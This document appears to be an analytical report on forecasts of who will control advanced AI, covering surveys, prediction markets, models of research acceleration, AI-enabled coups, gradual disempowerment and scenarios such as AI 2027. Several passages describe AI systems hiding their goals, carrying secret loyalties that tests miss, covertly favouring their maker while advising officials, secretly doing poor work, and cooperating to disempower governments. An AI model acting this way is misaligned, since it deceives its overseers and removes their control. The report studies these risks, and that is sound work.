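People can easily omit that condition when they quote the 34 percent. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an American AIR-10 by the end of 2035 should put only 17 percent on a government-led project having built one by then. The answer also depends on when a forecaster expects the system to arrive, so two participants could agree about the government's chances in each period and still give different numbers. Four participants argued that AIR-10 might come within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise a project.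 Suppose a forecaster thinks the government's chance is 20 percent if AIR-10 arrives before 2030 and 45 percent if it arrives later. If the forecaster considers the two periods equally likely, the answer should be 32.5 percent. If the forecaster gives early arrival an 80 percent chance, the answer drops to 25 percent.

The workshop barely changed the participants' forecasts. Their initial answers accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the final ones, and the changes were small on average. Eight of the eleven participants said they had raised their forecasts because of the historical data, but they still ended far below the 59 percent that those data gave with equal weights. They may have had good reasons to think AI is different, or they may have stuck too closely to their first guesses.

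Only eleven people took part, and the organisers found them partly through their own networks, so the gap between forecasters and experts could be due to chance. They all answered before the Commerce Department took Claude Fable 5 off the market in 2026, which might have changed their view of what the government is willing to do.

### How many developers there will be, and how free

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy specialists how many actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026. Respondents positioned a slider on a scale from "two to three actors" to "dozens". About 46 percent chose the half nearer "two to three actors" and 54 percent the half nearer "dozens".

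The 54 percent is a share of respondents, so a forecast should not use it as the probability of diffusion. Most respondents leaned strongly toward one end of the slider or the other, and only 10 percent placed it between 40 and 60 on its 100-point scale. Averaging their answers would therefore point to an intermediate outcome that few of them expect. The slider also has no obvious place for a world with eight capable developers, which seems quite possible.

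CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from partner institutes abroad, and did not try to represent the wider population. About 84 percent of respondents were based in North America. Of those who answered questions about themselves, 73 percent said they were familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same about technical developments in AI.

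Expectations differed widely by age. Concentration was expected by 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49, 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over. The oldest group was also the largest, and about 57 percent of the other two groups combined expected concentration. The low end of the slider means concentration in the survey's notes, but the high end does in its passage on age. The age figures are probably labelled correctly, because weighting the groups by size gives 46 percent, the same as the overall result. Older respondents may remember earlier technologies that spread, or younger ones may follow AI more closely, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

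CFR also asked how particular events would affect the concentration of AI capability. More than 60 percent of respondents said that nationalisation of a frontier developer, or a serious accident, would concentrate capability. More than 65 percent said that a major open-weight release, or an alliance of poorer countries to pool computing, would spread it. Fifty-three percent said that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate capability, and 43 percent said the same of a binding treaty. These answers indicate which way to adjust a forecast after such an event, but not how much to adjust it or how likely the event is.

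Even if many developers can build advanced AI systems, governments may restrict their release. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier geopolitical questions. It asked them when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2030. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028 and a 75 percent chance by 2034.

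The survey closed on 10 June 2026, two days before the order against Fable 5. The institute did not count the order as resolving the question because the model was already on the market, so a panellist could have correctly judged the government's willingness to act and still not have seen the question resolve. Panellists who expected a late restriction argued that developers would voluntarily hold back dangerous models, so governments would not need to act.

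The panel also considered what kind of government might hold such powers. According to the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, China and Russia are currently the only authoritarian states among the ten largest economies. The median expert gave roughly a 25 percent chance that the number will be four or more by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number to stay at about two. These answers differ less than they seem to, because a forecaster can think two is the most likely number and still give four or more a 25 percent chance.

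Few forecasters expect an international body to take control. More than 80 percent of CFR's respondents thought countries' AI rules would be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. The largest group thought binding global rules would most likely start with an agreement between the United States and China. But in June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, where people make predictions without betting money, gave the two countries a 9 percent chance of agreeing before 2029 to limit frontier AI.

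### Bets on a takeover

Metaculus has also hosted the question *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) since June 2025. In October 2025, 82 forecasters put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 20 percent. By June 2026 the forecast had risen to 23 percent.

Kalshi, an American exchange, sells contracts on a similar event for real money. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the US government "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030, and nothing otherwise. Its price was 37 percent on 18 March 2026 (PredictMarketCap, 2026) and 40 percent in June (Octagon AI, 2026), according to two websites that follow such markets. These are the most recent prices available, and they predate the White House accord of September.

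A "Yes" price of 40 cents suggests a probability of 40 percent because a trader who thought the event more likely could expect to profit by buying. The "No" contract cost 62 cents in June, which suggests that "Yes" was worth at least 38 cents, so the two prices are consistent with any probability between 38 and 40 percent.

The precision of the market price is misleading, because hardly anyone had traded. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts in total, which could pay out at most $419. In April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later, with no news to explain either move. One trader with a few hundred dollars could have caused both.

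A market with such a distant deadline can also stay wrong for a long time. If the true probability of "Yes" is 30 percent, a trader who buys "No" at 62 cents can expect an average payout of 70 cents in about three and a half years, a return of roughly 3.5 percent a year. A government bond might pay as much with no risk, so few people have a reason to correct the price unless the exchange pays interest on the stake.

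Kalshi's record on other subjects doesn't settle how far to trust this contract. HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026) describes a watchdog group's analysis of 645 primary elections, which found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30 percent more often than Kalshi's prices implied. But the watchdog is an advocacy group, and it looked at prices from the day before each vote, which cannot show whether traders overrate or underrate an event several years away.

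### Adjusting for different deadlines

The Kalshi contract runs a year longer than the Metaculus question, so its probability should be higher even if both groups hold the same view. Converting each forecast to an annual rate removes this difference. If an event has probability P of happening within T years, and the chance is the same every year, then the annual rate is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

In October 2025, about 3.2 years remained until the Metaculus deadline. A 20 percent chance of a takeover by then works out to about 7 percent per year, because the chance of avoiding one each year is 0.80^(1/3.2), or 93.3 percent.

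| Forecast | Probability | Years left | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2025, before 2029 | 20% | 3.2 | 7% |
| Metaculus, June 2026, before 2029 | 23% | 2.55 | 10% |
| Kalshi, March 2026, before 2030 | 37% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Kalshi, June 2026, before 2030 | 40% | 3.55 | 13% |

The Metaculus forecast of a takeover rose from 20 to 23 percent over eight months in which none occurred. With less time left, it should have fallen to about 16 percent if the annual risk were unchanged, so forecasters had in effect raised that risk by nearly half.

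Extending the June rate on Metaculus to Kalshi's deadline gives about 30 percent, which also shrinks the gap between the two sites from 17 points to about 10. The Kalshi market has so little money in it that those 10 points are weak evidence of a real disagreement.

Forecasters may not expect the risk to be the same every year, as a constant-risk calculation assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave three dates for the first restriction on a release. If each date means the end of that year, the implied risk is about 11 percent a year until 2028, 18 percent in 2029 and 2030, and 16 percent from 2031 to 2034. The extra year in Kalshi's takeover contract is unusual because a new president takes office in January 2029. Traders who expect the next administration to be more interventionist could agree with Metaculus about every earlier year.

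People are also bad at adjusting probabilities for the length of the forecast period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a nuclear war with a 1 percent chance each year. The chance of at least one over a century is 63 percent, but someone who adds the yearly risks gets 100 percent and someone who averages them gets 1 percent. Forecasters who rely on their impression of how aggressive a government is may give much the same probability for any deadline. If someone in October 2025 had given a 20 percent chance of a takeover before 2029 and the same chance of one before 2036, the first answer would imply 7 percent a year and the second about 2 percent, although the person's opinion of the government was the same.

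The workshop's 34 percent cannot be converted to an annual rate because the formula applies only to the chance that an event happens by a certain date. The 34 percent is the chance that the government leads a particular project if that project succeeds.

### What counts as control

After accounting for different deadlines, much of the remaining spread between forecasts comes from differences in definitions. This table includes two more Metaculus questions, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* and *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*.

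| What has to happen | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The group that builds the first AGI belongs to a nationalised organisation | 69 forecasters, December 2024 | 12% |
| The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | Metaculus forecasters, June 2026 | 23% |
| A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10, if an American project does so by 2035 | 11 workshop participants, 2025 | 34% |
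| The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi traders, June 2026 | 40% |
| Any frontier AI company undergoes "hard" nationalisation before 2030 | 2 forecasters | 40% |
| Any frontier AI company undergoes "soft" nationalisation before 2030 | 2 forecasters | 75% |

The word "any" makes the Kalshi contract easier to satisfy than the workshop's question. If the government took over a failing company with one useful military project, "Yes" could pay out even if every leading developer stayed independent. Conversely, the government could lead a consortium of willing companies to AIR-10 without taking over any of them. In the workshop, the two forms closest to a takeover, nationalisation and legal compulsion, together received only 7 of the 34 points. The participants may therefore have thought a forced takeover much less likely than the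 traders did, despite giving a similar headline number.

Two forecasters are too few for their numbers to matter, but their answers show what happens when someone combines several companies. For soft nationalisation, the five highest figures were 34 percent for some company not listed by name, 25 each for OpenAI and xAI, 22 for Anthropic and 12 for Google DeepMind. If the five events were independent, the chance of at least one would be

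1 − 0.66 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.78 × 0.88 = 75 percent

This is exactly the figure they gave for "any" company. But nationalisations would probably happen together, since one law or war could lead the government to take over several companies at once. If the government took over either all five or none, the chance of at least one takeover could not exceed the lowest single figure, 12 percent. The chance for "any" company therefore depends heavily on how closely the nationalisations are linked, so a forecaster who starts from individual companies needs to estimate that too.

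A government stake in an AI company is the most likely source of a dispute over wording. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked whether the government would invest in the two companies. A passive stake of 5 percent should not count as operational control on Kalshi, but it might count as soft nationalisation under a loose definition. A stake with a veto over model releases would be harder to classify, because officials could control the most important decision while the company ran everything else.

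Rules for unclear cases also affect forecasts. The betting market *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, which uses the same two categories, counts an outcome as "No" if it is still unclear 30 days after the deadline. A secret agreement that gave an intelligence agency control of a model would therefore not be counted as a takeover, so forecasters who expect secrecy should give a probability below their true estimate of government control.

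All the questions in the table also assume that control would move to a state. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), 55 forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that a company would gain a kind of power that states now hold. That is close to the table's 12 percent for nationalisation, but the two outcomes are not mutually exclusive, since a company might become a military power because a government had armed it.

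### The record of long-range political forecasts

Most research on forecasting covers forecasts of a year or less, while many of these questions run to 2030 or 2035. Older long-range forecasts are hard to check. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1977 prediction that the average American car would reach 27 to 29 miles per gallon, which could refer to new cars or to every car on the road. Open Philanthropy adds that, before a forecast's date arrives, governments may stop publishing the statistics needed to score it.

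Tetlock and colleagues had an unusual set of forecasts that avoids some of these problems. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists and generalists for the probability that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, including secession. By 2022 they could score all the answers. They had chosen things that change slowly, with 5 to 25 percent of cases changing over 25 years, to give forecasters a fair chance.

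The follow-up article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports forecasters' accuracy as an AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen country that acquired them as more likely to do so than a randomly chosen country that did not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. On 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Border changes were harder to predict. Even the 5-year forecasts scored only 0.86, though no group fell below 0.75 over any forecast period.

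Specialists forecast better than generalists on nuclear weapons, and their advantage grew with time, but they had no advantage on borders. A published comment, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that nuclear programmes are so technical that a well-informed outsider will miss important facts. A border war may depend more on a leader's decision, which experts on the region can't foresee either. Forecasts about AI involve both kinds of question. Knowledge of chip factories should help in forecasting who will be able to make advanced chips in 2035. Expertise may help less in forecasting whether a president will seize a company, because that also depends on a leader's decision.

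These scores are less impressive than they appear, because a high AUC requires only a good ranking, and almost anyone could have ranked North Korea above Ireland. A forecaster who gave every future nuclear power 60 percent and every other country 50 percent would score a perfect AUC of 1 while vastly overestimating how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Similarly, forecasters might know that the government is more likely to take over a company with military contracts than one that sells writing software, and still be far off on the probability of either takeover. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and a rushed schedule for the forecasters.

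They also rescored the answers against histories that nearly happened, which showed that one large event can change which forecasters appear skilled. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney doubt that this evidence applies to their own question, since government leadership of an AI project is not obviously a slow-moving variable. The shorter-range forecasts in Tetlock's original project are a closer comparison. Experts who predicted changes of policy or of national leaders up to five years ahead had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates. A government takeover of an AI company would be a change of policy and could well follow a change of leader. The policy experts' greater knowledge of Washington is therefore not enough reason to give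 their 40 percent more weight than the forecasters' 28 percent, and in either estimate a departure from the historical base rate needs a reason.

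## Models and scenarios of how control could shift

Forecasters might depart from the historical base rate because advanced AI could change who is in control in ways that no earlier technology could. Such changes have not happened, so there is no data on them, and forecasters have to use models and scenarios instead. A model shows what would follow from certain assumptions, and a scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of events. Neither gives a probability on its own, but both can show which assumptions a forecast depends on, and forecasters can already check some of those assumptions.

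*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) groups experts by what they expect superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, to lead to. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds it first can easily disarm everyone else. Proponents of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the technology's power but predict that its builders will lose control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks while states, companies and markets continue much as before. Anyone who makes a persistence forecast therefore assumes something close to the replacement doctrine, even if they have never considered the other two.

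### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability grows by a factor of G each year, a lead of t years is worth a factor of G^t. A three-month lead is worth

10^0.25 = 1.8

when capability grows tenfold a year, and

1,000^0.25 = 5.6

when it grows a thousandfold. Capability here means a quantity that can multiply, such as the amount of computing that older methods would have needed for the same performance. Being ahead by a factor of 5.6 on that measure need not mean having 5.6 times as much power over anyone.

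Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years. If AI sped up AI research enormously, a lead of the same few months would mean a much larger gap in capability. The leading company might then have AI that neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend against.

Her argument also depends on how much governments come to need AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, police and armed forces will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. If only one company's AI is good enough, a government has to rely on that AI for protection against the company. An AI trained to obey the chief executive could then work inside the government like a foreign double agent. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that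 threaten the US military.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note with weakly held conclusions, makes a similar argument about any project, public or private. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the project might be able to build an army, disarm other powers and stop competitors from catching up. It could hand power back, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to. The argument holds only if progress is rapid, lasts long enough and depends little on anyone outside the project.

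Forethought considers a company the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over. Forethought expects such a takeover if the first AGI project is private, and worries that officials would set up the new arrangement in haste. A reader of Cotra's essay also thought partial or full nationalisation much more likely than a company overpowering a state. A forecaster could therefore accept all these writers' claims about the value of a lead and still expect a government to end up in control.

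### Competitors, thieves, suppliers and governments

A competitor that is three months behind on the same path will reach the leader's present level in three months, however fast both are growing. The leader will have advanced further by then, but the competitor will be able to do whatever the leader can do today, such as finding and repairing the same flaws in a power grid's software. A leader that wants lasting control has to do something irreversible in those three months or lengthen its lead.

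Open-weight models limit a leader's advantage, but less so when progress is fast. In 2026 they trailed the best closed models by about four months, which amounts to a factor of 2.2 at tenfold annual growth and a factor of 10 at thousandfold growth. A leader can also stop releasing its best models, so that competitors can't study them and the public doesn't know how far ahead it is. To prevent this, Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. She also considers trying to keep several companies level, but thinks a tighter race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

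A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its capability without doing the research. But the thief needs computing capacity to keep up. If capability grows a thousandfold a year, a three-month-old copy is behind by a factor of 5.6. Theft could therefore end a lead if the thief has plenty of chips, but otherwise it helps only for a while. Forethought warns that countries left out of an AGI project might steal its model or even attack the project, and that this is more likely if they expect the project to rule them.

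Suppliers can stop a leader only if they act quickly enough. SpaceX has to give Anthropic 90 days' notice to end their data-centre agreements, and that notice period would use up almost all of a three-month lead. If ASML refused to sell chip-making machines, the refusal would take years to have much effect. Suppliers have more leverage before an acceleration begins, or if the leader needs many more chips to continue it. Forethought points out that other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential chip-making components, to gain access to a national project's model. An international project that included the whole supply chain would remove the threat of withheld components.

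Governments have shown they can act faster than this. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on the day the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict the model. But officials can give such an order only if they know what a company has, and in 2026 even OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand what their agents were doing. Governments also lose some of this power if they depend on the developer. In March 2026 the Defense Department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so it evidently believed it could manage without them. If a similar order in 2029 allowed five years, Cotra's argument would be much stronger.

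### Whether AI research sustains its own acceleration

A lead becomes much more valuable only if AI progress speeds up a great deal. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when better AI would speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating AI research would not guarantee it, because new ideas may become harder to find and experiments still need chips.

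Their rough estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score described earlier. Improving the efficiency of training algorithms by 1 percent adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. Suppose each extra point makes AI research x percent more productive. The original improvement then leads to 0.065x percent more research. Past growth rates suggest that a given percentage increase in research effort brings about the same percentage improvement in algorithms. The improvement therefore fully replaces itself when

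0.065x = 1, so x ≈ 15

If each additional point in a model's score raised productivity by more than 15 percent, each round of improvement would be larger than the last. To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, a 1 percent improvement leads to a second of about 0.6 percent and a third of about 0.35 percent, so each round is smaller than the last. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to cross the 15 percent threshold.

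The fourfold figure is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own productivity and because people's labour is only one of the inputs to research. A lower figure would strengthen the conclusion about the past. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise in the gain per point. If, hypothetically, productivity had reached 1.5 times its original level after eight points and 4 times after all 16, the gain per point would have been 5 percent over the first eight and 13 percent over the last eight, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, citing OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

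Two of them wrote a note about the work, *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The note calls the numerical estimate "very loose" and says that nobody can yet rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The 9 percent figure is therefore evidence that such an acceleration had not begun, but much weaker evidence about 2028. Experts surveyed in 2025 thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was plausible but unlikely.

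The mathematics may also make the most extreme outcomes harder to reach. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that capability can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the time needed for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. Growth that doesn't meet this condition can still be faster than exponential, which might be enough to make a three-month lead decisive. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that AI systems are substantially less likely to improve themselves than most accounts of AI risk assume. For example, a system might avoid building a successor whose goals it could not predict. But in Cotra's argument a company directs the research, so this reluctance would matter only if the system could refuse or secretly do poor work.

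An acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues expect it first in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. A company with such a lead might break into almost any computer network, yet still need years to build weapons and have no special skill at politics. A forecast based on Cotra's argument should therefore specify which capabilities give the leader power over a state, since a lead in coding may arrive long before one in weapons or politics.

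### Seizing power without human cooperation

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could take over a country without being far ahead of the rest of the world in AI. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working and most citizens not to resist. Any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems do the soldiers' and officials' work, the group needs far fewer people to cooperate.

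Suppose that a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is

0.98^100 = 13 percent

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 90 percent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but replacing people with AI would still remove many of the points where a coup can fail.

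*Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several ways to gain control of military AI. A government might train it to obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. A developer might give it a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and later models might inherit that loyalty. A group with much better AI for hacking might break into many military systems at once. The group in control could be a president's circle, a company's leaders or a foreign state, so knowing that a coup is possible is not enough to predict who would gain from it.

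Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. That record would normally justify a very low forecast, but it partly reflects the fact that coups have needed human soldiers, so Lucas's objection to extrapolating past relations applies. A few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene, and a group with AI that could do the same would not need to replace a whole army. It would still need the armed forces to have put AI in charge of weapons or essential communications, and a company's ability to train a capable model does not guarantee that.

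A few people can change how a widely used AI system behaves. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. Users noticed within hours because the change was so crude. A subtle change that affected only rare military decisions would be much harder to spot. Cotra wants companies to train models to put the law above the company, and to have internal controls that stop anyone from secretly changing that priority. She notes that an outside party would have to check that they had done so.

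The plotters might also lose control of their own AI. An online comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that they would have to trust it, because most people would oppose their plan and supervisors would be hard to find. A misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself. A forecaster who expects a small group to attempt a coup should therefore assign some of the probability of its success to the AI ending up in control.

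Wealth and control of information could lead to much the same result without a coup. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. A company called Apex AI gets only three seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035 its systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options, while covertly favouring the company. A control map based on votes would show Apex AI in the minority. To find out who was really in charge, an investigator would have to see whether the council decided differently when it used another company's AI.

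### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody seizes it and AI never makes a sudden leap. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they need human work, so they tend to fail if they neglect people's basic needs.

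If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that has people check every decision is slower than its competitors, so it either reduces the checking or loses business. Workers earn a smaller share of national income, so their spending has less influence on what companies produce. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to represent its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to protect their place in the economy through politics.

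Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or government payments, but they have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction.

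The control map might not change during this process, since shareholders would still elect directors and ministers would still sign orders. But Dahl's measure M would fall close to zero for a minister whose signature had almost no effect on what happened. Suppose officials reject 100 of 1,000 AI recommendations this year but only two of 1,000 five years later. The AI's advice may have improved, or the officials may have become unable to judge it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the officials reject.

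*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It notes that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters because a long plateau would give legislatures and courts time to adapt. A different reply, known as the replacement doctrine, is that people would keep participating in the economy as owners and consumers even if machines did most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this and still be right about relative disempowerment. Owning shares in an automated company gives people control only if they can understand and change what it does.

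Oil-rich states provide a partial test of the claim about taxes, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers but still need human soldiers and civil servants. The evidence from these states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause authoritarian rule. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will no longer depend on taxing people. The United States is still far from that condition, since individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2024.

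This argument does not depend on research accelerating, so the finding by Cunningham and colleagues is not evidence against it. The argument is less relevant to short-range forecasts, because a gradual loss of influence is unlikely to determine which official can block a model release in 2028. By 2045, however, that loss could make the official's title a poor indicator of who has control.

### How scenarios are built

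Scenario writers usually aim for a useful range of futures, without claiming to have found the most likely one. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, a method that typically has four steps:

1. List the variables that matter, such as the speed of progress, the number of leading developers and the role of governments.
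2. Give each variable a few possible values.
3. Write out the combinations and discard those that contradict themselves.
4. Choose a few very different combinations and write a story for each.

Four variables with three values each already give 81 combinations, so five stories can cover only a small part of what might happen.

The five scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and whether one actor or many develop the most advanced systems. Each scenario splits into two endings at a branch point. In the slowest scenario, Plateau, the branch point is a 2027 training run by a fictional company, FrontierAI, using five times more compute than any public model has used. In the fastest, Take-off, it is whether the AI systems really have the goals they appear to have. The table gives the endings of both, from the online version of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*.

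| Ending | What happens at the branch point | Who has control at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | The training run brings only modest gains | Control is widely spread, with cheap models running on phones and laptops |
| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | The run succeeds, and an open-weight developer matches it four months later | Nobody can recall the copies; governments ban new open releases above a certain size |
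| Take-off: The cognitive revolution | AI systems continue to act broadly for human welfare | AI systems run organisations and people approve their decisions; governments keep some control |
| Take-off: Loss of control | The systems had been hiding their goals | One AI system that the others built to represent them all |

One ending of a different scenario, Big AI, leaves a few companies with so much control over AI that even governments cannot challenge them. In another of the ten endings, the United States, China and the EU monitor one another's AI supply chains, in an uneasy balance of power.

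The Plateau endings show that technical success can reduce control, because the breakthrough soon leads to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw. Take-off also differs from Cotra's argument in that no company is left alone in front. AI research accelerates enormously, but a Chinese competitor releases a superintelligent system two months after FrontierAI does. People still lose most of their effective control. Competition among developers would therefore protect people from domination by one company, but not necessarily from dependence on AI.

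Forecasters can compare a scenario's early steps with events. In Plateau, progress and investment stall by late 2026, but developers were still setting benchmark records that November and data-centre spending was still rising. In Take-off, government officials join AI companies' boards in 2026, but there was no public sign of that by early December. The stories were not meant as predictions, so these mismatches are not errors, but they give forecasters reason to put less weight on Plateau and to assess Take-off's account of research separately from its account of government.

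An older set of scenarios shows why that separation is useful. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper for the research organisation RAND, describes four possibilities for who could control AI development: American companies, the US government after a takeover, Chinese organisations after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and companies. American companies still lead in 2026, as in the first scenario. But in that scenario the government also leaves their behaviour largely alone, which did not fit the order against Fable 5. The scenario combined the power to build a model with the power to withdraw it, and different actors now hold them.

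### AI 2027 and the government project

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, follows one path in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would probably happen next, and tested their ideas in about 25 role-playing exercises. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research in 2027 while a Chinese competitor tries to catch up.

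AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of officials and company executives must decide whether to slow down after signs emerge that the AI built by OpenBrain, a fictional company, is misaligned. If the committee continues at full speed, the American and Chinese AI systems eventually cooperate to disempower both governments. If it slows down, the president transfers competitors' computing capacity to OpenBrain, and a small group of officials and executives controls superintelligence. Neither ending leaves much control with Congress, the public or other companies.

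In early 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of their other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the joint committee, which forms 30 months after publication in the scenario, would form after about 46 months, in early 2029. But governments may not move at the pace of technical progress, so the predictions about them need to be checked separately.

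| Event in *AI 2027* | Date in the scenario | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts to nationalise AI research and gather it around one company | Mid-2026 | No public sign; Moonshot and Z.ai have continued to release competing models |
| The US Defense Department quietly gives the leading developer a contract | Late 2026 | Happened openly in 2025, with four developers; the department excluded one of them in 2026 |
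| Military and intelligence staff join the developer's security team after China steals a model | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Officials and executives form a joint committee to oversee the developer | October 2027 | Not yet due |

*AI 2027* correctly predicted that the US government would become more involved as AI improved, though this was a fairly safe prediction. The scenario includes no public fight over a developer's terms of use, and nothing like the export-control letter that took Fable 5 off the market. In those respects, the government used its power over developers earlier and more openly than the scenario predicted. The claims that matter most for control, about joint management and the transfer of computing capacity, remain untested.

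In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, because he believed no start-up could protect or safely manage superintelligence. He thought AI developers and cloud companies might agree to work together under government direction, in a relationship like the one the Defense Department has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

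Aschenbrenner's forecast is not yet due, and it will be hard to score because of its wording. The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force both involve the government, but neither lets officials decide when a company starts training, and neither gives the government the finished model. By that stricter standard, no government-led project was publicly known in early December 2026. If the government signs a large contract for a secure data centre in 2028, Aschenbrenner could reasonably say he was right, while a critic could say the company was still in charge.

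### Why detail lowers probability

Every event that a scenario requires makes the whole scenario less likely. Suppose a government project needs five things to happen: AI automates most AI research, officials notice, the president decides to act, the developers comply, and the courts allow it. If each has an 80 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

0.8^5 = 33 percent

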